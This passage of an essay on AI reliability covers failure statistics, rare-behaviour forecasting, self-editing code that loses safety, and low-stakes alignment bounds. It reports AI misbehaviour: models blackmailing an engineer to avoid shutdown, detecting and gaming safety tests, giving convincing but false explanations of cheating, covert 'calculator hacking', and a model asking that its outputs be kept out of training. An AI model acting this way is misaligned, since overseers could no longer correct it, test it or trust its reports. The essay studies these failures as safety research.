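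Littlewood and Strigini also showed that reliability improves more slowly as testers find and fix more flaws. When a command-and-control system had failed 40 times in testing, its total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. Testing tends to find the flaws that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later flaw takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

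The software may still be safe. Bishop notes that realistic testing of critical software can usually show only that it fails dangerously no more than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If aircraft systems failed once in 10,000 hours and every such failure were fatal, the world's airlines would have around 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents, from all causes, was about 40. Engineers can evidently build systems that are far safer than they can demonstrate in advance, but they can't guarantee that safety without demonstrating it.

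Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, which depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. The second doubt is serious for AI systems, because the checker is often another language model.

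### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

A record of past failures can also help us estimate how much remains unseen. Alan Turing worked out a method for this while breaking the Enigma code, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. The Good-Turing estimate sorts n observations into kinds and counts how many kinds have occurred exactly once. If that number is f₁, then

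estimated chance that the next observation is of a new kind = f₁/n

Suppose the developer of the office agent has recorded 200 failures across its customers. Most are of kinds that have occurred repeatedly, such as double-booked rooms, but 12 kinds have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. At one failure a day, the developer should expect a new kind about every 17 days.

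We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 200 failures in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. For 12 of them it doesn't, so 6% would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. The next failure should also have about a 6% chance of being a new kind, provided that it comes from the same source.

The estimate gives the total probability of kinds of failure that nobody has yet described, but not what they are or how much harm they would do. One might be a misspelled name and another an emptied bank account. The estimate also leaves out failures that happened without anyone noticing.

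With a small record, the estimate may be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent observations from an unchanging source. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this error bound is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee for the 6% estimate is nearly useless. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 257,000 failures. These are worst-case figures, and the estimate is usually much more accurate. Statisticians are still refining the method. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) points out that the method's advantages are greatest for rare items, and that existing theory had not proved that it couldn't be improved.

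A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a kind of failure. If the developer includes the supplier, amount and date in the definition, the 200 failures may all be unique, and the estimate will be 100%. If "the agent did something wrong" is the only kind, the estimate is zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) has the same problem in measuring how well a dataset covers the situations a system will meet. It first used 14 situations, each a physical activity recorded by wearable sensors. Dividing these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 situations, and more of the probability then lay in situations with little data. With even finer distinctions, situations with fewer than five examples held about 95% of the probability. The dataset had only about 1,500 recordings, so sparse coverage is unsurprising, but the results show how strongly the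 estimate depends on the categories.

An update can make the estimate obsolete by introducing a failure mode that could not have appeared in the earlier record. The developer can limit this problem by repeating the calculation on recent failures alone. If 30 of the latest 200 failures are of a kind seen only once, up from 12, the updates may have opened up new ways to fail. This warning comes only after some of the new failures have happened.

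### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model generates each answer at random, with probabilities that researchers can often inspect, so they can study a harmful answer before it has ever appeared. Aircraft software usually doesn't offer this advantage. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used these probabilities to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested.

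Their method starts with a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the behaviour, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then use the ten highest scores to see how the score rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% and so on. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking events, implies that under fairly general conditions the score rises roughly linearly with log n, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They extend this line to forecast the worst query's score in a much larger set.

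In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to certify that there is none. Forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time. All the forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and relied on the assumption that queries after release would resemble those in the test. They also covered only behaviours chosen in advance.

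Repeating a query can reveal as much as trying new ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

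Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which needs fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled answers from that version. To correct for the alteration, they counted each harmful answer x as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. Averaging over all the samples gives an estimate of how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

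They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about making somebody feel inferior, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion, but after a simple rewording it was 1.5 in 1,000. Finding no harmful answers to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence about what the next user will get, since they will probably phrase it differently.

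Importance sampling will probably miss a failure that the original model can produce but the unsafe version hardly ever does, which is a particular problem for unforeseen failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the samples contain many failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem when researchers search for inputs that trigger a particular output. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds none, so the estimated probability is zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and concentrate on partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, but someone must still specify which failure to look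 for.

Williams and colleagues came closer to looking for failures nobody had named. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and separate graders measured how common the familiar kinds were. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

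GPT-5.1 had developed a habit that OpenAI called calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. In a retrospective audit, Williams and colleagues found that their method would have exposed the habit before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the habit was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had set their threshold for detecting one at about 0.003% of conversations, the same figure the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 clean trials.

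Forecasts for familiar misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations but which occurred in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so better engineering may reduce them. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was more useful when rates had changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

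Sample size still limits what such an audit can find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Simulating more conversations would raise that chance, but it would help much less with a failure that depends on a new ability, because old conversations may never give the model a reason to use it. For example, nothing in the office agent's work before it wrote its tool for ordering from a web shop would have prompted it to spend money there.

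## Does fixing a discovered flaw remove its cause?

The bound on residual risk assumes that every fix removes a flaw for good, but a fix may leave the flaw's cause in place. For example, the engineering firm's accountant narrowed the office agent's note about approvals so that it applies only to meeting rooms, but the agent still turns single complaints into general rules. The next complaint could lead to another note as broad as the original.

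A faulty version may also keep running after engineers have detected the failure, and even after they have a correct replacement.

### A shortcut that stopped being safe

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied detection, repair and replacement separately in controlled experiments. A language model, the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that carries out protected actions, such as writing to a folder or using a tool that needs a user's consent. The first program, called the founder, is correct. In each generation, the editor writes two new versions of one program, usually with instructions to make it more efficient without breaking any rule. Tests then determine which program may run. The simulated environment records every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorised one, and a program that refuses everything doesn't count as correct.

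Most of the running cost comes from checking permission. In one experiment, a full check cost 12 units, while looking up the version number of a token (the record that grants permission) cost one. An editor can therefore save money by having the program check once, store the answer, and check again only when the version number changes. This shortcut passed all the tests.

Then the service introduced delegated permission, which depends on the permission of someone further up the chain. If that person loses permission, the token becomes invalid, but its version number stays the same. The program with the shortcut finds the same number and keeps acting. The founder stops because it checks every time. The office agent made a similar mistake when it relied on the cleaning company's earlier approval after the invoice had changed.

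Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories (sequences of revisions), with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder each editing 24. After four generations, the researchers introduced either delegated permission or a similar rule about classified resources. Of GPT's 24 current programs, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed all the earlier tests. None of Sonnet's or Qwen's became unsafe, but Sonnet's often failed to carry out permitted actions. All the founding programs remained correct.

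GPT may have done worst because it was best at finding savings. But on another task, which used a real permission engine called Casbin, Sonnet's programs were the ones that failed.

The shortcut was flawed from the start, but the conditions that would make it cause failures did not exist yet. A tester could have found the flaw only by imagining a permission that changes while its version number stays the same.

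### How a detected failure stays in use

After the rules changed, Zhang and colleagues expanded the tests to cover the new rules, which exposed the failures. In histories where the editor kept revising the current program and the new tests determined which programs could run, every program was safe by the next generation. The failures lasted much longer in systems that keep an archive of past programs and run the one with the highest score. If nobody recalculates the scores after the rules change, an unsafe program keeps the high score it earned under the old rules.

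A second experiment used components of two published self-improving systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 48 histories. In 22 of these, the system kept using the same unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing because it relied on old scores, even though the archive always contained a correct program. In one history, the unsafe program dated from round 3 and had an old score of 0.108, but it scored zero on the new tests. The archive already contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, but the system never selected them.

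Recalculating the scores solved most of the problem. In that history, it brought the program from round 13 into use before the editor had written any new code. Zhang and colleagues also continued all 48 histories from round 20 to round 60, once with the old scores and once with refreshed ones. They then ran the selected programs on tests that had not been used for editing or selection and that combined longer chains of permission, several tokens and overlapping requests. The table shows how many of the 48 histories ended with an unsafe program and how many with a fully correct one.

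| Scores used | Unsafe, ordinary tests | Fully correct, ordinary tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Suppose it had stored decisions for requests A and B, and then the permissions changed. Checking A again updated the shared version number, which made the old decision about B look current. The ordinary tests missed this sequence, so the program got a perfect score on them.

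A failure can also return after a successful repair. In one history that always used current test results to choose a program, the selected program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93. These were four different programs, so each failure came from a new program the editor had written, not from an old one the archive had brought back. The failure most likely returned because the incentive to skip resource-intensive checks remained after the repair.

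A known failure can also persist without a change of rules. When a gate rejects every proposed update, the natural default is to keep the current version, even if it has failed the same tests. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and had GPT and Sonnet each propose two replacements per program. The tests rejected both replacements in six of GPT's cases and eight of Sonnet's. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the founder restored safety.

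A longer study followed 198 histories for 12 generations, with full testing from the fourth. From then on, the system ran an unsafe program in 346 generations, each time because the tests had rejected every alternative and it had kept its current program. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these, so a better editor may rarely face the problem. But a good final result can conceal earlier failures. All 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, although 39 of them had run an unsafe one earlier.

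Going back to an old version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. In another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program incorrect, including the founder. The system then had to pause until the editor produced a correct program, which took one generation in 23 of the 24 histories and two in the other. A pause like this would do the engineering firm little harm, since most invoices can wait a day.

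### Which version to repair

Engineers usually repair the version that failed. Zhang and colleagues compared this with revising the founder, using the same 42 failed programs, tests and information about the failures. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors revised the failed version, but only one was when they revised the founder. An editor that starts from the failed program probably keeps the assumption that led to the failure.

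The three editors in this comparison were relatively weak. When GPT and Sonnet repaired the same 42 programs starting from the failed version, GPT left none unsafe and Sonnet left one, so starting from the founder instead could improve little on that result.

Revising the founder rather than the current program does more to end failures than to prevent them. In tasks that required a user's consent, 61 of 72 histories became unsafe at some point when the editor always revised the current program, compared with 63 of 72 when it always revised the founder. At the end, 48 histories were unsafe when the editor revised the current program, compared with seven when it revised the founder.

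Some repairs undo the improvement that introduced the flaw. In one consent task, the program stored the user's agreement and kept using it after the user withdrew it. The repair added a condition that the agreement must date from the current state of the system. In a test, the repaired program correctly carried out two requests made before the withdrawal and refused two made after it. But its running cost rose from 16 units to 50 because it now asked the user every time. In the consent histories where the editor revised the current program to save money, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one also lowered the cost.

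Qwen3 Coder also produced lasting failures when instructed to make the code clearer and ignore cost, so cost pressure was not the only cause. With full testing from the start, all 288 histories in the main study ended with a correct program and still saved an average of about 43%, before the cost of testing. The savings exceed the cost of testing only if each version is used enough, which is harder to achieve in a system that updates often.

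The results come from small programs with reliable tests, rules supplied from outside, and a founder known to be correct. Few AI systems have all of these. No version of a neural network is known to be free of flaws, and restarting an agent from its original state would erase everything it had learned since. This loss is minor for a short program but serious for an office agent with a year of useful notes.

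### Fixes that cover only the symptom

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, gives an older argument for why the same kind of failure might keep returning in a new form. Suppose an AI's decision criterion ranks plan X highest, but its programmers dislike X and add a penalty P that they believe excludes every plan of that kind. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

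If U(x) is the value that the criterion gives to a plan x, the AI originally chooses the plan that maximises U(x). After the fix, it chooses the plan that maximises

U(x) − P(x)

The penalty lowers the total for X but leaves U unchanged. If X′ differs from X only in some detail, U(X′) is probably almost as high as U(X), and P(X′) is zero. So X′ scores higher than the quite different plans the programmers had hoped for. Yudkowsky's example is an early proposal to build AI that produces human happiness, followed by a series of problems and attempted fixes. If such an AI planned to drug everybody and its programmers penalised that drug, the best remaining plan might use a different drug.

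The argument is strongest for a system that searches widely for the best plan. A system that mostly repeats habits from its training may never find X′. Penalizing a harmful outcome also leaves fewer plans like X′ open than penalizing one of its causes. Cursor's programming model Composer gamed its reward in two ways that together fit Yudkowsky's pattern, though it is unclear whether fixing one led to the other.

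Anthropic has tested how far a fix spreads beyond the failure that prompted it. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

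Judged by that test alone, the flaw appeared to be almost eliminated. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A test is useful because its results indicate how the model would behave in many situations that nobody has tried. Once the model has trained on similar cases, the results no longer fairly represent that behaviour.

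They then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, whereas in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well on the test as a set of test-like examples about 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

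Such transfer is still unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies models' internal workings, so this judgement comes from people with unusually good access. It is compatible with the earlier success, which concerned one family of failures in older models, but it suggests that developers can't count on repeating that success for the next flaw.

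### Flaws that nobody sees

Repairs, broad or narrow, begin when somebody notices a failure, but some harms develop too slowly for anyone to report. If the engineering firm's staff gradually lose the ability to check an invoice because the agent always does it, no single day's work will look like a failure.

There is little evidence about such harms. In one of the few measurements, Anthropic surveyed 2,000 Claude users and followed up with 624 people six months later. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, their average rating of their own capability had fallen by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. These changes in self-ratings are small and may be unrelated to Claude. Slow harms are generally hard to find because somebody has to choose the right thing to measure in advance and then wait months, by which time the system may have changed many times.

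Other flaws stay hidden because the model behaves differently in tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory called Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ability rose in the Chinese models from almost nothing to near the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

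Simple arithmetic shows how much this can weaken a clean test record. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of real cases, recognises a fraction a of the tests, and never fails a test that it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − a)p. After n tests without a failure, the 95% limit on p is no longer 3/n but

3/((1 − a)n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests, the upper limit on p rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests put no limit on p.

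Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for right and wrong descriptions. Developers who rely on such tests may therefore work on failures that seldom happen in real use and miss some that do.

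An experiment on a different kind of misbehaviour gave a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

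Some of the cheating in the same experiment almost went unnoticed. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as dishonest, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code. Someone who trusted the explanations would have changed a grader that was correct and left the model as it was.

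Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a good way to catch this kind of problem but is becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers are therefore studying the models' internal workings.

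Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases where it took a situation to be a test without saying so. The training does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

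Testers who can locate a model's awareness of a test can try to alter it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering (directly changing the model's internal activity as it runs) worked better than complex methods.

Training may have the same problem. During reinforcement learning, an internal model at OpenAI sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some examples it avoided behaviour that the training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be left out of the training. Its motives may have been good, but training can correct only the behaviour a model shows during training, so developers who repair flaws this way need the model to behave as it ordinarily would.

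### Removing a whole class of flaws

A repair based on a good diagnosis can address the cause of a flaw, which the pessimistic view of repairs underrates. The founders in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived the new permission rules because they checked with the authoritative source every time. A developer who understands this can forbid programs to rely on stored permissions, which prevents every failure caused by an outdated permission, including failures under rules that don't exist yet. Checking every time makes the programs more expensive to run.

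Kutasov and colleagues also began with a diagnosis. They considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training for other abilities, or safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In a dramatic situation where it could act, the model might have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes much science fiction about dangerous AI.

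Several results supported the third explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to that character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour even though the stories did not target blackmail. Alignment also kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that stage had caused the misbehaviour.

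The researchers based their remedies on this diagnosis. In one experiment, training on positive stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The quality of the explanations also mattered. The model trained on ethical advice misbehaved about 1% of the time, but 19% of the time when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises helped too, even though the tools were of no use in them.

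Related work supports the idea that explaining the reasons for a behaviour affects how training generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Examples of good behaviour alone may therefore not determine which values a model learns, and an explanation can help.

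AI systems can also do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This could make repairs much faster, but only for failures that somebody has already described well enough to measure.

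These results are good evidence that a fix can improve behaviour well beyond the case that prompted it, but weaker evidence that it corrects every failure with the same cause. A model might score better because training made it quicker to recognise an ethical dilemma as a test, and an audit can rule this out only if the model doesn't recognise the audit. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of failures and don't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if the training encourages it, which is a particular concern when a system keeps learning from its users' reactions.

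At the engineering firm, the accountant could replace the agent's rule about approvals with the reason for them, which is that a person should agree to each expense knowing the amount. An agent that applied this reason consistently would have queried the cleaning company's tripled invoice and asked before spending money through a web shop. The accountant would not have needed to foresee either case, but would have had to trust the agent to apply the reason in untested situations.

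## What can be guaranteed when every single mistake can be repaired?

Many of the office agent's possible mistakes, such as a double-booked room or a small overpayment, are minor and reversible. For mistakes like these, online learning theory can provide a guarantee that holds whatever situations arise, without anyone having to list the situations in advance or estimate how likely they are.

### Regret bounds

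Online learning is a game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the learner sees a situation and chooses an action. The adversary then reveals the right action, and the learner suffers a loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary stands for whatever chooses the situations, which could be a fraudulent supplier or plain bad luck. After T rounds, regret compares the learner with the best policy in some chosen set, judged in hindsight on the same situations:

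Regret(T) = learner's total loss − total loss of the best policy in the set

A useful regret bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round, Regret(T)/T, tends to zero.

Even when every mistake can be repaired, a learner can't be guaranteed to keep up with the best policy if the set of policies is unlimited. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the example of an adversary who picks the right action at random each round, so the learner can only guess. An unlimited set would contain some policy that happened to be right every time, and the learner would fall steadily further behind it.

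The set therefore has to be learnable, which means that its Littlestone dimension, d, is finite. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the set is always right. Suppose the agent has to learn the amount above which the accountant wants to see an invoice, and this limit is a whole number of cents up to €10,000. There are about a million possible limits. If the agent always does what most of the remaining limits would require, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it will make at most 19 mistakes, whatever amounts the suppliers choose. But if the limit could be any real number, an adversary could keep halving the range of possible limits forever, and d would be infinite.

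Accountants are not perfectly consistent, so there may be no policy that is always right. In that case, according to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021), the best achievable regret is of the order of √(dT). If we ignore d and the constants, this is about 1,000 units of loss over a million rounds, or an average of 0.001 per round. Over a hundred million rounds, it is about 10,000 units, or 0.0001 per round.

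The bound holds for every possible sequence of situations, including those that nobody has imagined. It doesn't depend on how probable they are, so Knightian uncertainty does not weaken it. But it only guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the best policy in the set. If every policy in the set pays repeat invoices without checking the amount, the agent can have zero regret and still pay the cleaning company three times too much.

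Regret can also leave out lasting damage. As Plaut and colleagues explain, the standard model compares the learner with the best policy on the same sequence of situations, even if the learner's actions influenced that sequence. Suppose a rude email from the agent drives away the firm's cheapest supplier. From then on, the best policy is also evaluated without that supplier, so the loss never counts as regret.

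### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI safety. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

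Developers in such a situation do not need to anticipate difficult cases, because they can train the system on the cases that occur. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while. People judge its new decisions, the developers retrain it on those judgements, and its behaviour improves. Since each bad decision does little harm, the total harm during the period of adjustment should also be small.

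Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, and k the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

ρk√T

The shortfall can never exceed ρT, so if the unstated constant is 1, the bound is informative only when T is greater than k². Suppose the office agent makes 100 decisions a day. If its developer retrains it daily, k is 100, and the bound becomes informative after 10,000 decisions, or 100 days. With weekly retraining, k is 700, and the bound becomes informative only after 490,000 decisions, or more than 13 years. The agent may do much better than this worst case, but the guarantee depends heavily on quick correction.

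Christiano handles lasting damage differently from the standard model. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI produces output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. If y_t is the actual output and y*_t the aligned one, the total shortfall is

Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The sum works because the value of the future after one actual output equals the value of acting in an aligned way from the next step. U_t now includes the loss of the supplier, because it includes everything that follows from the email. But the people who give feedback on the email must then also judge its later consequences.

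Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate U_t exactly, because the right decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. A more modest goal is to do as well as an aligned system according to the best available estimates. Retraining also shifts the problem of recognising new situations from the model to its judges. If criminals invent a new kind of invoice fraud, the accountant has to recognise it before the agent can learn from the accountant's feedback.

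Feedback can also be quick but wrong. Users' ratings, for example, made GPT-4o more sycophantic. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that training on human feedback makes the remaining problems less visible. Christiano does not think low stakes are automatically safe either. Even if there were so many safeguards that any big change took thousands of days, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

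The argument also works only if the training process learns from the feedback. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights in many small steps. It has a proven regret bound of order √T when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold. If training can't find the best possible model, this should handicap aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find.

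This is reasonable for comparing two AI systems, but the engineering firm is choosing between the agent and the accountant, who may be better than any model training can find. Catastrophic forgetting is another reason for doubt, because a learner that keeps doing badly whenever old situations return can't have low regret.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a safety argument of this kind would require for a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Its training feedback comes from debates in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner. Training continues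 for as long as the agent is in use.

The sketch allows for imperfect feedback. Suppose that even a system that has learned to do well in these debates makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases. The bound on total harm is then of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

If ρ and k are both 1 and ε′ is 1%, each term is 100 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. As the system keeps learning, the average harm per decision tends to 0.01 instead of zero. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in the judging to cancel out during training, but systematic errors do not. If every judge overlooks the same flaw, the resulting harm is part of the second term.

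Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that each remaining mistake does as much harm as it could, and ask how many it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose that sabotaging a research project requires 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. On average, it would then take about ten bad actions per run, too few to sabotage the project. However, continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage. Mistakes could also add up across runs if the agent found a way around the reset.

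They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". One major gap is that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out. They also think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition.

### Controlling the rate of errors

A regret bound does not limit how often a system is wrong, because even the best policy may often be wrong. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a way to control the error rate directly. Suppose the office agent forecasts a range for the amount of each coming invoice, so that the accountant can set money aside. An error is an invoice whose amount falls outside the forecast range.

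Ordinary conformal prediction looks at how far off past forecasts were and makes the next range wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of them. This gives a 90% chance of covering the next invoice if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. The assumption fails when prices rise or the agent changes. Gibbs and Candès therefore adjust the method after every round:

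α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the error rate the method aims for when it sets the range in round t, and γ is the size of the adjustment. The term err_t is 1 if there was an error and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, α was 0.1 and γ was 0.005. Each error then lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next range. Each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one error.

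The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible amount, so no error can occur and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so an error is certain and α_t falls. The adjustments therefore can't add up to much in either direction. Since their sum depends only on the number of errors, the error rate must approach the target. After T rounds,

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

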